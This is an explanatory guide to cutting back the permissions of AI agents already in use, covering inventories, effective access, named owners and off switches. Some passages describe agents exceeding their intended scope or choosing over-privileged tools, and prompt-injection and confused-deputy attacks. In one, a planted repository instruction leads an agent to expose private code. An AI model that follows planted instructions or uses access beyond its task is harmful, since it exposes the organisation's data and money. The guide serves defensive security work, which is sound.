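# Reducing the permissions of AI agents already in use: inventory, suspension and redesign

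## How agents already in use come to hold too much access

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, within the access someone has given it. Companies run agents on help desks and in software development, security operations and customer support, and many of these agents can reach far more data and systems than their work requires. The excess usually builds up through ordinary choices at launch and afterwards, rather than through one bad decision. By the time anyone reviews it, other people's work often depends on the agent.

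### What an agent is made of

In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and the cyber security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance called *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It describes an agent as a language model combined with external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows. The model reads its instructions and any information it has received, then selects the next step. A tool is a function the model can call, such as one that searches a mailbox or sends a payment. Memory carries information from one step or run to the next. A trigger is the condition that starts the agent, such as a new email or a scheduled time.

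An agent's tools rely on credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that a system accepts as proof of who is making a request. The model may propose any action, but a payment system carries out only what the credential allows. An instruction in the agent's prompt to leave supplier records alone does not change those permissions. An attacker can also override the instruction fairly easily through prompt injection, by planting text in an email or web page that the model follows as if it were an order.

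An agent can get its authority in two ways. With delegated access, it acts with a person's account or consent and can do what that person can do. With an agent identity, it has its own account, which an administrator can limit or disable without touching anybody's personal account. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives an example of how far delegated access can exceed what a task needs. A developer uses an older kind of token to connect a coding assistant to GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code. The assistant now has about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the developer can open. Summarizing the open issues in one repository needs only two read-only tools. Researchers at Invariant Labs reported in 2025 that a malicious instruction in a public repository could cause an agent with this much access to copy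 its user's private repositories into public view.

In practice the two kinds overlap. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), a survey report from an industry body, describes agents that often borrow human or shared identities. An agent may also use its own account for one system and an employee's token for another. Its permissions in any one system therefore understate its effective access, which is everything it can reach, including through other accounts, tools and agents.

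### How access grows

Least privilege is the principle that an account should hold only the permissions its work requires. The usual reference is "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems", a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. The principle is meant to limit the blast radius, the most damage an agent could do with its access, whether the cause is an attacker, a bug or a poor choice by the model.

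Agents make least privilege harder to follow from the first day. A conventional script performs the same steps each time, so its author can list the permissions it needs, but an agent chooses its steps as it works. As Parkinson and colleagues point out, a set of permissions wide enough for every task an agent might do will often be too wide for any one of them. A team under pressure to show results grants a broad role anyway. *Least privilege for AI agents*, a July 2026 Microsoft post, describes the fastest route to long-term risk as granting an owner or administrator role to unblock a pilot and never revisiting it once the pilot works.

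An agent can also end up with too much access when its work changes. Microsoft describes a team that gives its agent a general reading role because the first task only involves reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, which requires permission to write. Redesigning the role would be slow, so the team grants wider permissions than the new task needs and leaves the old reading access as broad as it was.

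Other agents have too much access from the start because they inherit it from an existing account. Some builders run an agent on their own account. Others reuse a service account, which is made for software rather than a person, and the agent gets every permission that the account's earlier jobs required. When several agents share one secret key, people can't tell them apart in the logs. Cancelling the key would also stop all of them at once, which gives people a strong reason to leave it in place.

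An agent can also gain too much access through a combination of separately approved connections. Mail, files, support tickets and code may each look harmless to the person who approves that one connection. But an agent with all four can copy a confidential file's contents into a ticket that outsiders read, which none of the approvers agreed to.

These problems would matter less if organisations later removed permissions, but most remain as standing permissions, which an agent holds whether or not a task needs them. Microsoft notes that temporary access without an expiry date becomes permanent in practice. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026, Help Net Security) quotes Raghu Nandakumara of the security vendor Illumio, who says organisations leave an agent's access in place because "no one wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful". Nandakumara adds that they tell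 themselves they will tighten the access once they understand the agent better, but rarely do.

### The procurement agent

The Five Eyes agencies illustrate most of these causes with one invented case. An organisation sets up an agent to approve purchases and correspond with vendors. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract repositories, and evaluates those permissions only once, at deployment. Over time, other agents start to rely on the procurement agent's outputs and trust its actions implicitly.

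An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow that everybody had rated low-risk, and through it can use all the agent's permissions, including those to modify contracts and approve payments. Because the requests come from a trusted account, no alert goes off and the audit logs look legitimate. Security engineers call this pattern a confused deputy, in which a party with little authority gets one with more authority to act for it. The attacker didn't need a flaw in the finance system. If the agent had held only the permissions it needed for purchase approvals, the attacker would have gained only those.

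### What the guidance recommends, and for whom

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Each agent should have a distinct identity with its own keys. Operators should keep a registry of approved agents, periodically compare it with the agents actually running, and deny access to any that aren't listed. The agencies want a human to approve high-impact actions before an agent takes them. They also want the system to issue credentials at the moment of each privileged action, instead of using long-lived ones. They advise starting with little access and expanding it in phases.

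Most of this guidance is for people who have not yet deployed an agent. Its ten pages of practices for securing agents follow the order of a new project (designing, developing, deploying, operating), and only the part on operation, about three pages, applies to agents already in use. According to that part, operators should log changes of privilege and audit them for drift, and the first of its ten recommendations on privileges and authentication is to limit each agent to the minimum access its task requires. None of the ten explains how to find that minimum for an agent that has been running for a year with far more access than it needs.

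A few lines elsewhere in the guidance come closer to addressing agents already in use. One, in the design section, is about comparing the registry with the agents actually running. In the deployment section, the agencies advise rolling back an agent's autonomy and access "in response to failures". But the procurement agent had not failed. It did its job until the attack, and an agent with too much access will often appear to work normally. If followed literally, the rule about low-risk tasks would have kept this agent from ever handling payments, but it doesn't tell the organisation how to get from the agent it has to the one it should have built. Much of the usual advice on least privilege has the same gap.

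### How common the problem is

The most direct recent evidence is a survey by the research and consulting firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA). It appeared at the end of August 2026, and Cequence Security, which sells security products for applications and agents, paid for it. EMA questioned 202 IT and security decision-makers at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. According to the trade outlet TechInformed, 71% of respondents worked for organisations headquartered in North America.

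EMA asked how confident respondents were that their agents did not have more access than they needed, and 94% were very or somewhat confident. It also asked how they provision agents. The answers, as SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) gives them, were these:

| How agents get their access | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Least privilege, scoped to the task | 32.7% |
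| Broad standing access, reviewed periodically | 38.1% |
| Broad access, rarely or never reviewed | 7.9% |
| The full permissions of whoever deployed the agent | nearly 11% |
| No consistent process | almost 9% |

Together, the two results mean that at least six in ten respondents were confident about access they had not limited to the task. The overlap would still be large if the exact percentages were somewhat off. *New Cequence & EMA Research*, a summary by the survey's sponsor, Cequence Security, describes the remaining two-thirds as running on broad standing permissions under periodic, rare or no review, but only 46% chose those answers. More importantly here, TechInformed reports that the provisioning question concerned new agents. Older agents may well have more excess access, but the survey does not establish this.

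In the same sample, 65% said that an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access. Of all respondents, 29% reported measurable impact and 36% a near miss. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), an April survey paid for by the AI security vendor Zenity, found that 53% had seen agents exceed their intended permissions. Both figures are indirect evidence of excess access. When an agent acts outside its purpose, some system has usually accepted its credentials for that action, so its permissions were wider than intended.

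Illumio published the other large survey of the autumn, which Zorz reported in October. It covered 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, in ten markets according to *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026). Seventy per cent said they now let AI take decisions and actions that would have required human approval a year earlier, 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards, and 24% said AI had reached data it should not have. Lagonsin also reports that 69% thought limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. Yet only 25% named an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any answer.

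All three surveys are backed by vendors that sell some remedy for the problem, and all rely on what respondents say about their own organisations, with no inspection of the accounts. The responses are still some evidence, because a security manager has little to gain from reporting that agents run with their deployer's full permissions. The surveys suggest that excess access is common among large organisations with agents, but they cannot show how much of it a typical agent holds.

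Researchers have directly measured excess access in the kinds of automation that preceded AI agents. Microsoft, itself a vendor, reported in 2023 that identities in the cloud accounts it analysed used 1% of their permissions. In 2022, Igibek Koishybayev and colleagues examined 447,000 GitHub workflows (scripts that run automatically, for example when a developer changes the code) and judged 99.8% of them over-privileged. Parkinson and colleagues cite both figures. *Automatic Security Assessment of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2022) covered 131,168 workflows, of which 62% declared no permissions and ran with whatever the default token allowed. In *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025), the share was 71.2%, but the samples differ, so the increase doesn't prove that the problem is getting worse. In the later study, most faults were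 omissions, and the most dangerous errors, such as exposing a secret, were rare. Developers took care over the acute risks but left the default permissions in place because the workflow ran either way.

These studies predate most agents now at work or concern ordinary scripts. The same excess access is worse in an agent because a model can use any permission the agent has been given, whereas a script uses only those its code calls for, unless someone tampers with it. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2026 test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios in which a tool with lower privileges would have done the job; six of the agents picked an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases.

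### Why cutting back is a different job

The designer of a new agent starts with no permissions and adds them when tests fail, so no one outside the project notices a missing one. Someone who removes excess permissions from a running agent discovers a mistake when real work fails, for example when a supplier isn't paid. Colleagues notice a broken workflow the next morning and know whom to blame, but no one sees a theft that narrower permissions prevented. Almost everyone involved is therefore more comfortable leaving the permissions alone.

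The other difficulty is knowing which permissions an agent's work relies on. A system's settings list what an agent may do but not which permissions a given piece of work needs, and the person who granted them may have left. Logs could help, but 46% of EMA's respondents could not easily produce a complete record of one agent's actions over the previous 30 days, and in Illumio's survey only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Even a complete record of the past month can miss a permission needed for a job that runs once a year. The work therefore begins with an inventory, a maintained record of each agent and what depends on it, and narrower permissions come late in the sequence.

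Access settings alone don't show whether a permission is still needed. For example, a procurement agent whose stated purpose is to approve purchases might also be able to modify contracts. That permission may be left over from the pilot, or another agent may rely on it every quarter to renew supply agreements.

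## Taking an inventory before changing anything

For each agent, the inventory should show who owns it, which credentials it uses, what it can reach and what depends on it. Microsoft's *Agent sprawl is the next identity sprawl* reduces the task to four questions: how many agents exist, who created them, what they connect to and what data they can reach. Even counting the agents is harder than it looks, because two careful people can get very different totals for the same company.

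### What counts as one agent

There is no agreed standard yet for what counts as one agent. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, gives the hypothetical example of an agent that starts seventeen instances of itself to work on a network, and asks whether that makes one agent or seventeen. Counting devices doesn't resolve this, because several agents may share one device, and one agent may use several devices and sessions at once (*Agentic Communication Networks*, 2026). In a February 2026 concept paper, the US standards body NIST asked whether an agent's identity should be short-lived or persistent, according to the web-agent company TinyFish.

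Software vendors have had to choose what to count as one agent. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a security product for company computers, counts each combination of user, device and agent type separately. A coding assistant that one person runs on two laptops therefore appears twice. This works for finding software, but both copies may use the same access token, and then nobody can limit one without limiting the other.

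An inventory is most useful for cutting access when each record covers something people can stop and limit separately. Seventeen copies with the same instructions, tools and credentials belong in one record, with a note of how many usually run. A coding assistant that forty developers run on their own accounts needs forty records, because each copy can reach different things. A sub-agent goes under the agent that starts it, unless it has its own credential or keeps running after that agent stops. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that operators can't always see when an agent creates sub-agents, so the record should at least note whether the agent can create them. Two agents that share a service account need separate records, and both should point to a single entry for the shared credential so that people can see that disabling the account stops both agents.

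### Where to look

No single system lists every agent, so people have to combine several partial lists. NHIMG's *AI agent discovery exposes the NHI visibility gap in enterprise IAM*, from a group that publishes on the security of machine accounts, describes agents that leave fragments in several logs but don't appear by name in a central list. Even the discovery product from the identity vendor Okta relies on separate feeds for agents on laptops, agents on agent-building platforms and consents given in company-managed browsers.

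An inventory usually starts with the identity provider, the system that manages a company's accounts and sign-ins. In Microsoft Entra, new agents generally have agent identities, and a field in the audit log marks their activity. But Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains that agents from earlier versions of its building tools may exist as ordinary application accounts. A search for agent identities can therefore miss some of the oldest agents, which have had the most time to accumulate access. It also misses any agent that signs in with a person's account, because the log shows only that person's name.

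Many outside agents gain access when an employee clicks "Allow" on a consent screen, which gives the agent a token for that person's mail or files. *Shadow AI Agents*, by ScrambleID, another identity vendor, recommends sorting these consents by breadth and date, then reviewing any that cover mail, files, calendars or the staff directory and have no known owner. ScrambleID calls this the most productive search, which is plausible because the data is already in one place and shows how broad each grant is. The search won't find AI features inside applications the company already uses. Obsidian Security's *The AI Agents Your Security Tools Can’t See* reports nearly 70,000 uses of such features across its customers in 30 days, none of which created a new consent. The figure comes from a browser extension that Obsidian sells, and it counts uses rather than agents. Many of these features may only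 summarise text.

Agents that run on servers often use API keys, secret strings that a program sends with each request. Keys turn up in secret stores and build system settings, but a search of both will miss any copy that a developer pasted into a script. A list of keys also shows what software can reach, but not whose software it is. Cloud logs can help identify the owner because they record which account called which service and when, but they cover only one provider's cloud and go back only as far as the company keeps them. NHIMG notes that discovery also tends to fail in personal developer accounts and in applications the company doesn't manage. An agent on a vendor's servers may be visible only as outgoing traffic. According to Canale and Soulis, network logs show a connection to a model provider but not the program behind it, so an approved application and an unapproved script look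 alike.

The platforms on which people build agents keep lists of them, and these lists are the quickest way to find those agents. A company needs the list from every platform it uses, though, and Plumb (2026) reports in *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* that the median enterprise now runs three platforms at once. Skipping these lists is risky because an agent built inside an existing platform may leave no trace in sign-in logs, browser data, expense records or consents. CloudEagle, which sells software-management tools, argues that all four sources record something a person did.

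Agents often reach their tools through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic released in 2024. The agents' configuration files list these servers, so reading them reveals connections even when an agent isn't running. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's study of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed. Some configuration files are in a user's profile and others are inside code projects. Canale and Soulis's detector reads only those in the profile, so it misses servers listed only in project files.

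The paper's main experiment measured how much a scan of a Windows laptop can find. The researchers wrote 12 artificial agents, nine harmless workloads and a few other test cases, and ran the whole set five times. A search for known program names found none of the 12 agents, because home-made scripts have no product name. Two behaviour-based rules, which looked for a program that holds an internet connection and runs commands, found nine and ten of the agents, but each also flagged four of the nine harmless workloads, including the routine installation of a software package. The paper's own detector also checks whether the program is connected to a known AI service. With ordinary user rights, it found each of the 12 agents in at least three of the five runs and flagged nothing harmless.

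As Canale and Soulis acknowledge, these results overstate the detector's performance. They had corrected it after seeing some of the same tests, and every scan ran within seconds of the agent starting. In a longer trial, the detector reported an agent with an intermittent connection in only 15 of 40 scans. It missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside a Linux virtual machine on the laptop, and one that reached its model through an unlisted relay. In all five runs with administrator rights, it missed the intermittent agent because the agent's calls and the scans kept the same rhythm. An hourly scan could miss a short nightly job every night for the same reason, so it's better to scan at irregular times.

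Expense records can reveal tools that no technical scan covers, such as a subscription on a department's company card. *Inheriting the Receipts* (Brockway, 2026) says approved assistants should appear in purchasing records, but browser extensions, plug-ins from personal accounts and agents that teams build for themselves usually won't. The records are often poor even for paid software. *A scramble for visibility and control, as spend surges* (Hale, 2026) reports that fewer than a third of organisations know what they spend on AI software.

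That leaves the staff, who know an agent's purpose and who would complain if it stopped. But they may keep quiet about it. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 study of 48,000 people in which 61% had avoided revealing that they used AI and 44% admitted using it in ways that broke their employer's policies. Promising not to punish anyone who registers an agent by a given date should help. Asking which tasks now run automatically may also help, since some people won't think of their overnight script as an agent.

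### What to write down

AWS's *Decommission unused agents and prevent agent sprawl* recommends recording each agent's purpose, owner, deployment date and dependencies, and tracking when it last ran. NHIMG's *What should teams do first when AI agents are already in production?* adds the agent's tools, its data, and each credential, with its expiry date and how to revoke it. Recording how each agent was found also helps, because similar agents may turn up in the same place.

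Consider an invented invoice agent. It signs in with a former employee's account, reads a shared mailbox, matches invoices to purchase orders, edits supplier records and releases payments every night. It has an extra job each quarter and another once a year, which nobody has noticed yet. After a first pass, its record might look like this:

| Field | First entry for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Pays supplier invoices |
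| Owner | Unknown; the person whose account it uses has left |
| Location and trigger | Agent-building platform; nightly schedule |
| Deployment date | Unknown; at least two years ago |
| Credentials | Token for the former employee's account, no expiry date; separate key for the payment system, other users unknown |
| Configured access | Read mail, look up purchase orders, edit supplier records, pay approved suppliers |
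| Effective access | Unknown |
| What depends on it | Suppliers and the finance team; perhaps others |
| Last run | Last night; rarer jobs unknown |
| How found | Recent sign-ins by someone who has left |

A record with this many gaps is still useful, because the gaps show what to ask next. An agent like this needs a much fuller record before anyone changes its permissions, but that can wait until the first list is done. An old last-run date can be misleading. AWS notes that agents for tax season, quarterly reports or disaster recovery look idle most of the time but are essential when needed.

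### Configured and effective access

The permissions in the agent's own settings are its configured access. For the invoice agent these look reasonable, but its effective access, meaning what it can actually do, is much wider. The mail tool signs in with the former employee's account. A director once gave that account access to the director's own mailbox, so the agent can read that mailbox too. Although the agent is limited to paying approved suppliers, it can send money to a stranger by changing the bank details in an approved supplier's record and then paying the new account. It needs both permissions to do this.

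*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls it "authority drift" when an agent's permission at a tool becomes broader, harder to attribute or longer-lasting than the permission it received at the start of a task. Coarse permission labels are part of the cause. A label such as "files.read" doesn't specify which documents the task needs, who may receive them or when the access should end.

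An agent's reach can also extend through other people and other agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes an agent that can't open sensitive data itself but can approve somebody else's access to it. The paper also counts the actions of any other agent that an agent can influence as part of its reach. It treats every channel between two agents as open in both directions, since even a reply can carry a malicious instruction back. This cautious assumption will overstate some agents' reach, but it suits a first inventory, where overlooking a route is the more serious mistake.

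To establish an agent's effective access, someone has to find out which account each of its tools uses and look up what that account can do in the destination system, including through its group memberships. They then have to follow the agent's output to whoever acts on it. Logs can't replace this work, because they show only the access an agent has used. If the invoice agent can open the director's mailbox but never has, that access won't appear in any log. Tracing every agent this way would be slow, so it makes sense to begin with those that handle money, sensitive data or other accounts.

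### Why the inventory comes first

The simplest argument is that nobody can deliberately cut access they haven't found. Canale and Soulis give it a mathematical form. Suppose an organisation retires a share δ of its unapproved AI tools and scripts each month. A fraction φ of them are agents, each of which creates σ new ones a month. Leaving aside what employees add, the stock is then multiplied every month by

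1 − δ + σφ

and it grows exponentially once σφ exceeds δ. If σφ is 0.1, retiring 5% a month leaves a stock that grows by 5% a month, while retiring 15% makes it shrink towards a stable level. The numbers are only illustrative, and the authors know of no measurement of σ. But the conclusion about discovery doesn't depend on them. If people can't find the agents, δ includes only those that their users happen to abandon.

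An administrator can, however, block a whole class of accounts without knowing what is in it. Microsoft documents a policy that stops every agent identity in an organisation from signing in. This would stop agents that nobody has listed, but it would also stop useful ones, and it would miss the invoice agent, which signs in as a person. Microsoft warns that blocking agent identities may push teams to build agents on generic accounts, where they are harder to tell apart from other software. A blanket block could therefore make the later search harder.

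Another reason to wait is that revoking one credential may leave others working. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called VERA that deliberately keeps access to a shared agent open as long as at least one independent chain of authorisation remains valid. The same thing can happen unintentionally in a company that has never mapped its agents' credentials. If an administrator disables the former employee's account, they may believe the invoice agent is off, but it has lost only the mailbox and can still make payments with the payment system's own key.

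It is a mistake to cancel a shared credential that unrelated work also needs. If a payroll export uses the same payment key as an invoice agent, revoking the key could stop salary payments. Microsoft warns that features may fail quietly after someone disables an agent identity, so it can take days to connect the failure to the change.

All three arguments are sound, but they only establish that people should understand an agent before they cut its access, not that they must first list every other agent in the company. Even when a credential is shared, people only need to find its other users, which is a far smaller job than a full inventory.

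### When a full list would take too long

A full list of agents may take months. If an organisation waits for it before reducing any permissions, its most dangerous agents keep their excessive permissions for as long as its harmless ones do. The list may never be complete, since NHIMG notes that an inventory of agents can change faster than approval processes can keep up.

A first list needn't take long. Roval AI, a small vendor, outlines a ten-day search that covers expenses and purchasing first, then consents and API keys, then network traffic. This is a plan without measured results, and ten days won't find everything. Consents and keys are a better place to begin than expenses, because they show what agents can reach rather than what the company pays for. NHIMG recommends starting with consents that nobody approved, service accounts with broad cloud permissions, and any agent that can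 reach sensitive data without an approval step.

Once people know an agent's owner, its credentials and what depends on it, they can reduce its access while colleagues continue to look for other agents. From the first day, they can also refuse to widen any agent's permissions until it has a record in the inventory, which takes little effort and breaks nothing that already works.

An agent that is causing harm, for example by leaking data, deleting records or paying the wrong people, should be stopped without waiting for the inventory. Each hour of investigation adds to the damage, and interrupted work will nearly always be the smaller loss. Someone should stop the agent with the quickest control available, revoke every credential they know about, and save the logs and configuration. They should then keep looking for other credentials, since the agent may still have one that works.

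NHIMG goes further in separate advice on unmanaged agents. It tells organisations to isolate a newly discovered agent's credentials, tools and data before deciding whether to approve, repair or retire it. Such an agent may already hold credentials and data access that no owner can explain, and isolating it first makes it less likely to become a route for an attack. But NHIMG concedes that an immediate shutdown may disrupt customer-facing work. Shutting down the invoice agent the night someone finds it would leave suppliers unpaid, although there is no sign that it has done anything wrong. A missing owner is a good reason to investigate an agent ahead of others, but it isn't evidence that the agent has done harm or that nobody depends on it.

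### Checking what the search missed

Organisations tend to overestimate how much they have found. Canale and Soulis cite one vendor's report, based on its own customers, that security teams see roughly a third of the AI in use. An organisation can make its own estimate by comparing two independent searches, a method that biologists use to count wild animals. Suppose that consent records reveal 60 agents and a staff survey reveals 50, with 30 on both lists. The survey has found half of the agents in the consent records. If it has also found half of all agents, the total is about 100:

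60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100

The two lists together contain 80 agents, so about 20 are still missing. This estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't make an agent more likely to be on the other. In reality, well-known agents tend to appear on both lists and private scripts on neither, so more than 20 are probably missing.

The calculation is of little use if both searches rely on the same evidence. Canale and Soulis compared their detector with a separate script on one of their own computers, and the results agreed for all nine tools they checked. They don't treat this as independent confirmation, because the script reads the same kinds of sources. Cloud logs and a staff survey would make a better pair. A company could also set up a few harmless test agents of different kinds, such as those Canale and Soulis have published, and see how many the search finds.

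After the first search, software can regularly compare the registry with what is running. *AI Trust OS* (2026) describes a scheduled program that collects recent activity records and looks up the source of each one in the registry. If there is no match, the program creates an entry marked as pending review and prompts an administrator to register the system properly, which includes assigning an owner. It also records every run, even when it finds nothing new, so an auditor can confirm that the checks took place. However, it can find only systems whose activity records it receives.

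The comparison should include every live sign-in, not just those the identity provider labels as agents. The invoice agent's sign-ins appear under a person's name, so they look ordinary until someone compares them with the personnel department's list of people who have left. Whoever runs the inventory should also ask owners about registry entries with no recent sign-ins, as AWS recommends, rather than delete those entries.

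AWS recommends quarterly reviews, and Microsoft's *Manage AI agents across your organization* does too. Brockway argues that quarterly reviews no longer keep pace with how companies adopt AI. An automatic comparison can run every day, which leaves the quarterly meeting for matters that need human judgment, such as whether an agent is still worth keeping. Even a daily comparison will miss some agents for a long time. One that runs only at the end of the financial year may not sign in for many months after the search begins, so the registry needs a full year of comparisons before anyone can rely on it to include agents that rarely run.

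## Owners, and the difference between personal and production agents

The invoice agent's record has no name in the owner field, so nobody can confirm that it still needs the shared mailbox or approve a change that might delay a night's payments. A first inventory will probably contain other agents with no listed owner, and each needs one before anyone reduces its permissions. Someone also has to find out whose work would suffer if the agent stopped, because that determines how carefully to proceed.

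### What an owner is

An owner is the named person who answers for an agent and has the authority to change or stop it. People often mistake someone else for the owner. The builder wrote the agent's instructions and connected its tools, but may not know whether the business still needs it. Its users know whether the output helps them, but not always who else relies on the agent. A budget holder pays for the platform or the model, but may never have seen the agent work. The platform administrator can switch it off quickly without knowing the consequences.

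The same employee often builds, uses and owns a personal assistant. A production agent's owner should normally come from the team that relies on its work. Help Net Security's *How workflow changes increase agent security exposure* (2026), an opinion piece by the product chief of the security vendor Reco, gives a hypothetical example in which a support team's agent gains access to another repository and the employee who created the agent changes roles. The head of support can judge whether the agent needs the repository, while security staff assess the exposure and administrators adjust the access.

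Microsoft uses the word "owner" differently, which can lead to the wrong name in an inventory. In its identity system for agents, an owner is a technical administrator who manages credentials and configuration. The sponsor is the person who accounts for the agent's purpose and decides whether it should keep its access. Microsoft requires a sponsor for each new agent identity but makes technical owners optional. Anyone who copies names from Microsoft's system into an inventory should therefore use the sponsor's name.

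Companies don't agree on who is responsible either. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) covers a January survey in which the Cloud Security Alliance asked 228 IT and security professionals who is responsible when an agent does something unintended. Of these, 28% named security or IT, 25% named development or engineering, 18% named business or product owners, and 15% weren't sure. Responsibility for a mistake isn't quite the same as ownership, but the answers suggest that responsibility falls more often on people who can change an agent's settings than on people who know how valuable its work is.

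### What an owner must decide and answer

The owner decides whether the agent should keep running, which permissions its work justifies and when it should retire. Microsoft's *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities* adds that the owner also decides, in a security incident, whether the agent's behaviour is expected. Suppose the invoice agent changes the bank details of forty suppliers in one night. An administrator can't tell from the log whether this is an attack or the result of a bank merger that the suppliers announced last month, but someone in accounts payable probably can.

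ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, wants the record of every production agent to include its current owner, its purpose, its permitted and prohibited actions, and a plan for retiring it. The owner should be able to supply all of this. Before the agent loses permissions, the owner should also know what happens if it misses a run, who could do the work instead, and who makes decisions while the owner is away.

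None of this requires administrator rights. In Microsoft's system, an agent's sponsor can disable it but can't change its credentials, so the person who justifies the agent's access doesn't also configure it. Microsoft lists re-enabling an agent among the sponsor's powers in one passage but reserves it for technical owners in another. It's worth testing this on a harmless agent beforehand, because an owner who can't re-enable an agent may hesitate to disable it.

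Naming an owner achieves little if that person has no authority over the agent. In a survey covered by Help Net Security's *Most pros have seen AI hallucinations in IT operations*, 85% of IT professionals said that every agent and workflow in their IT organisation had a named, accountable owner, but only 42% said that accountability held up in practice. Two-thirds of the 2,000 senior technology executives surveyed by IBM (2026) said they were held accountable for AI systems they didn't fully control. A simple check is to ask the named owner whether they could have the agent stopped tonight without anyone's permission. If they couldn't, the person whose permission they need may be the real owner.

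Microsoft also lets a company make a whole group the sponsor, which gives every member the same rights. This helps when someone is on holiday. But in a group of twenty, each person may assume that another is checking, so one named owner with a deputy is safer.

### Named owners and off switches

In November 2026 the survey platform Gather asked 214 leaders about their control over agents. *AI agent governance has an off switch problem* (Zorz, 2026) reports that two in three couldn't cut off an agent in a single step. At most of their companies, agents could sign in with the credentials of the person they worked for. Most companies also used at least three sign-in methods at once.

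Most of the leaders were confident that they could list every agent in their company, but six in ten of those had found an agent in the past year that security hadn't approved or didn't know about. In an earlier Cloud Security Alliance survey, 82% of organisations had unknown agents, although 68% of respondents were confident that they could monitor theirs, according to The Paypers.

Gather also asked what agents could do without a person's approval and, a few minutes later, what ought to need approval. Half of the leaders gave at least one of the same actions in both answers. An owner who writes down an agent's permitted actions would at least expose such a contradiction.

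In the survey, companies where each agent had a named owner were nearly three times more likely to be able to cut an agent off in a single step. This is a correlation, and as Zorz notes, the survey can't show whether the owners or the off switches came first. A company that gives every agent its own identity in one central system might get both at once, because the system can require an owner's name when it creates the identity and can later disable the agent. Companies with only a few agents may also find both easier. Naming an owner for the invoice agent wouldn't by itself create an off switch, since the agent would still have separate credentials for the mailbox and the payment system, but the owner would have a reason to ask for an off switch.

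NewCore (2026) presents the survey as its own study, but the company has a commercial interest in the results. The Next Web's *NewCore raises $66m to give AI agents a corporate identity* describes the platform it sells, which manages the identities of employees and AI agents. Its chief executive, Zohar Alon, told Zorz that owners and off switches go together because the owner's name belongs on the agent's identity in the system that issues its credentials. He may well be right, but his explanation is also an argument for NewCore's product. The figures on off switches and unknown agents are more useful than the correlation, because leaders gain little by admitting to either problem.

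### Tracing the owner of an orphaned agent

An orphaned agent still has access but no current owner. Its record may be blank, or it may name someone who has left, changed jobs or never learned that the agent was theirs. Microsoft's system can cause the last of these problems automatically. When a sponsor leaves, sponsorship passes to the sponsor's manager. *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities* says this ensures that a human is always accountable. But Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that nobody is told about the transfer unless the company has set up notifications, so the manager doesn't know that the agent exists. The search for an owner should therefore start with a message to whoever the record names.

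Automatic checks for missing owners have a similar weakness. Microsoft's *Manage orphaned flows when the owner leaves the organization* includes a script for Power Automate, a tool for building automated workflows. The script lists all workflows whose owners and co-owners no longer have an account in the company's directory. It would miss a workflow like the invoice agent, because the former employee's account still exists. It would also miss one whose owner now works in another department.

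If the record doesn't lead to anyone, four kinds of evidence may help. For the invoice agent, they might look like this:

| Where to look | What it can reveal | Result for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Creation logs | Who built the agent, and when | The log doesn't go back far enough, but the platform lists the former employee as creator |
| Consents and keys | Who authorised each connection | The former employee connected the mailbox; a treasury administrator issued the payment key |
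| Billing | Whose budget pays for the agent | A central IT budget that covers the whole platform |
| Recipients of its output | Who uses the results | Accounts payable, which gets a list of failed payments each morning |

Creation logs and consents usually identify the builder, who may remember who asked for the agent. Billing records are most useful for finding an owner when each department pays for its own agents. The people who receive the agent's work are usually the best lead, because they know whether they still need it. ISACA suggests that auditors choose one completed workflow and trace it back to the original human request. For an orphaned agent, tracing the workflow forwards to the people who act on the result also helps. In this case, they report to the head of accounts payable, who had assumed IT was looking after the agent and now agrees to own it.

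### When nobody claims the agent

If the search fails, a senior manager should appoint a temporary owner. The previous owner's manager is the obvious candidate, and a rule in the Microsoft 365 admin center transfers ownerless agents to that person in bulk. But it covers only agents made with the Agent Builder tool. Microsoft staff confirmed in May that such rules didn't run on a recurring schedule, so someone had to remember to run one after an owner left (Microsoft, 2026).

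The head of a team that receives the agent's output, if there is one, is a better choice than a manager who has never heard of the agent, since such a manager is little better than no owner. Platform administrators are easy to find, but they rarely know what an agent's work is for. Microsoft doesn't make them sponsors by default, to avoid overburdening them.

Appointing an owner can itself widen that person's access. According to Microsoft, a new owner in Copilot Studio, another of its tools for building agents, gets access to all the agent's components and can delete them, while the previous owner loses access. It is safer to record a temporary owner in the inventory and leave the platform's owner setting unchanged until someone accepts the role permanently. The temporary owner can have the agent stopped or its permissions narrowed, but shouldn't approve wider access.

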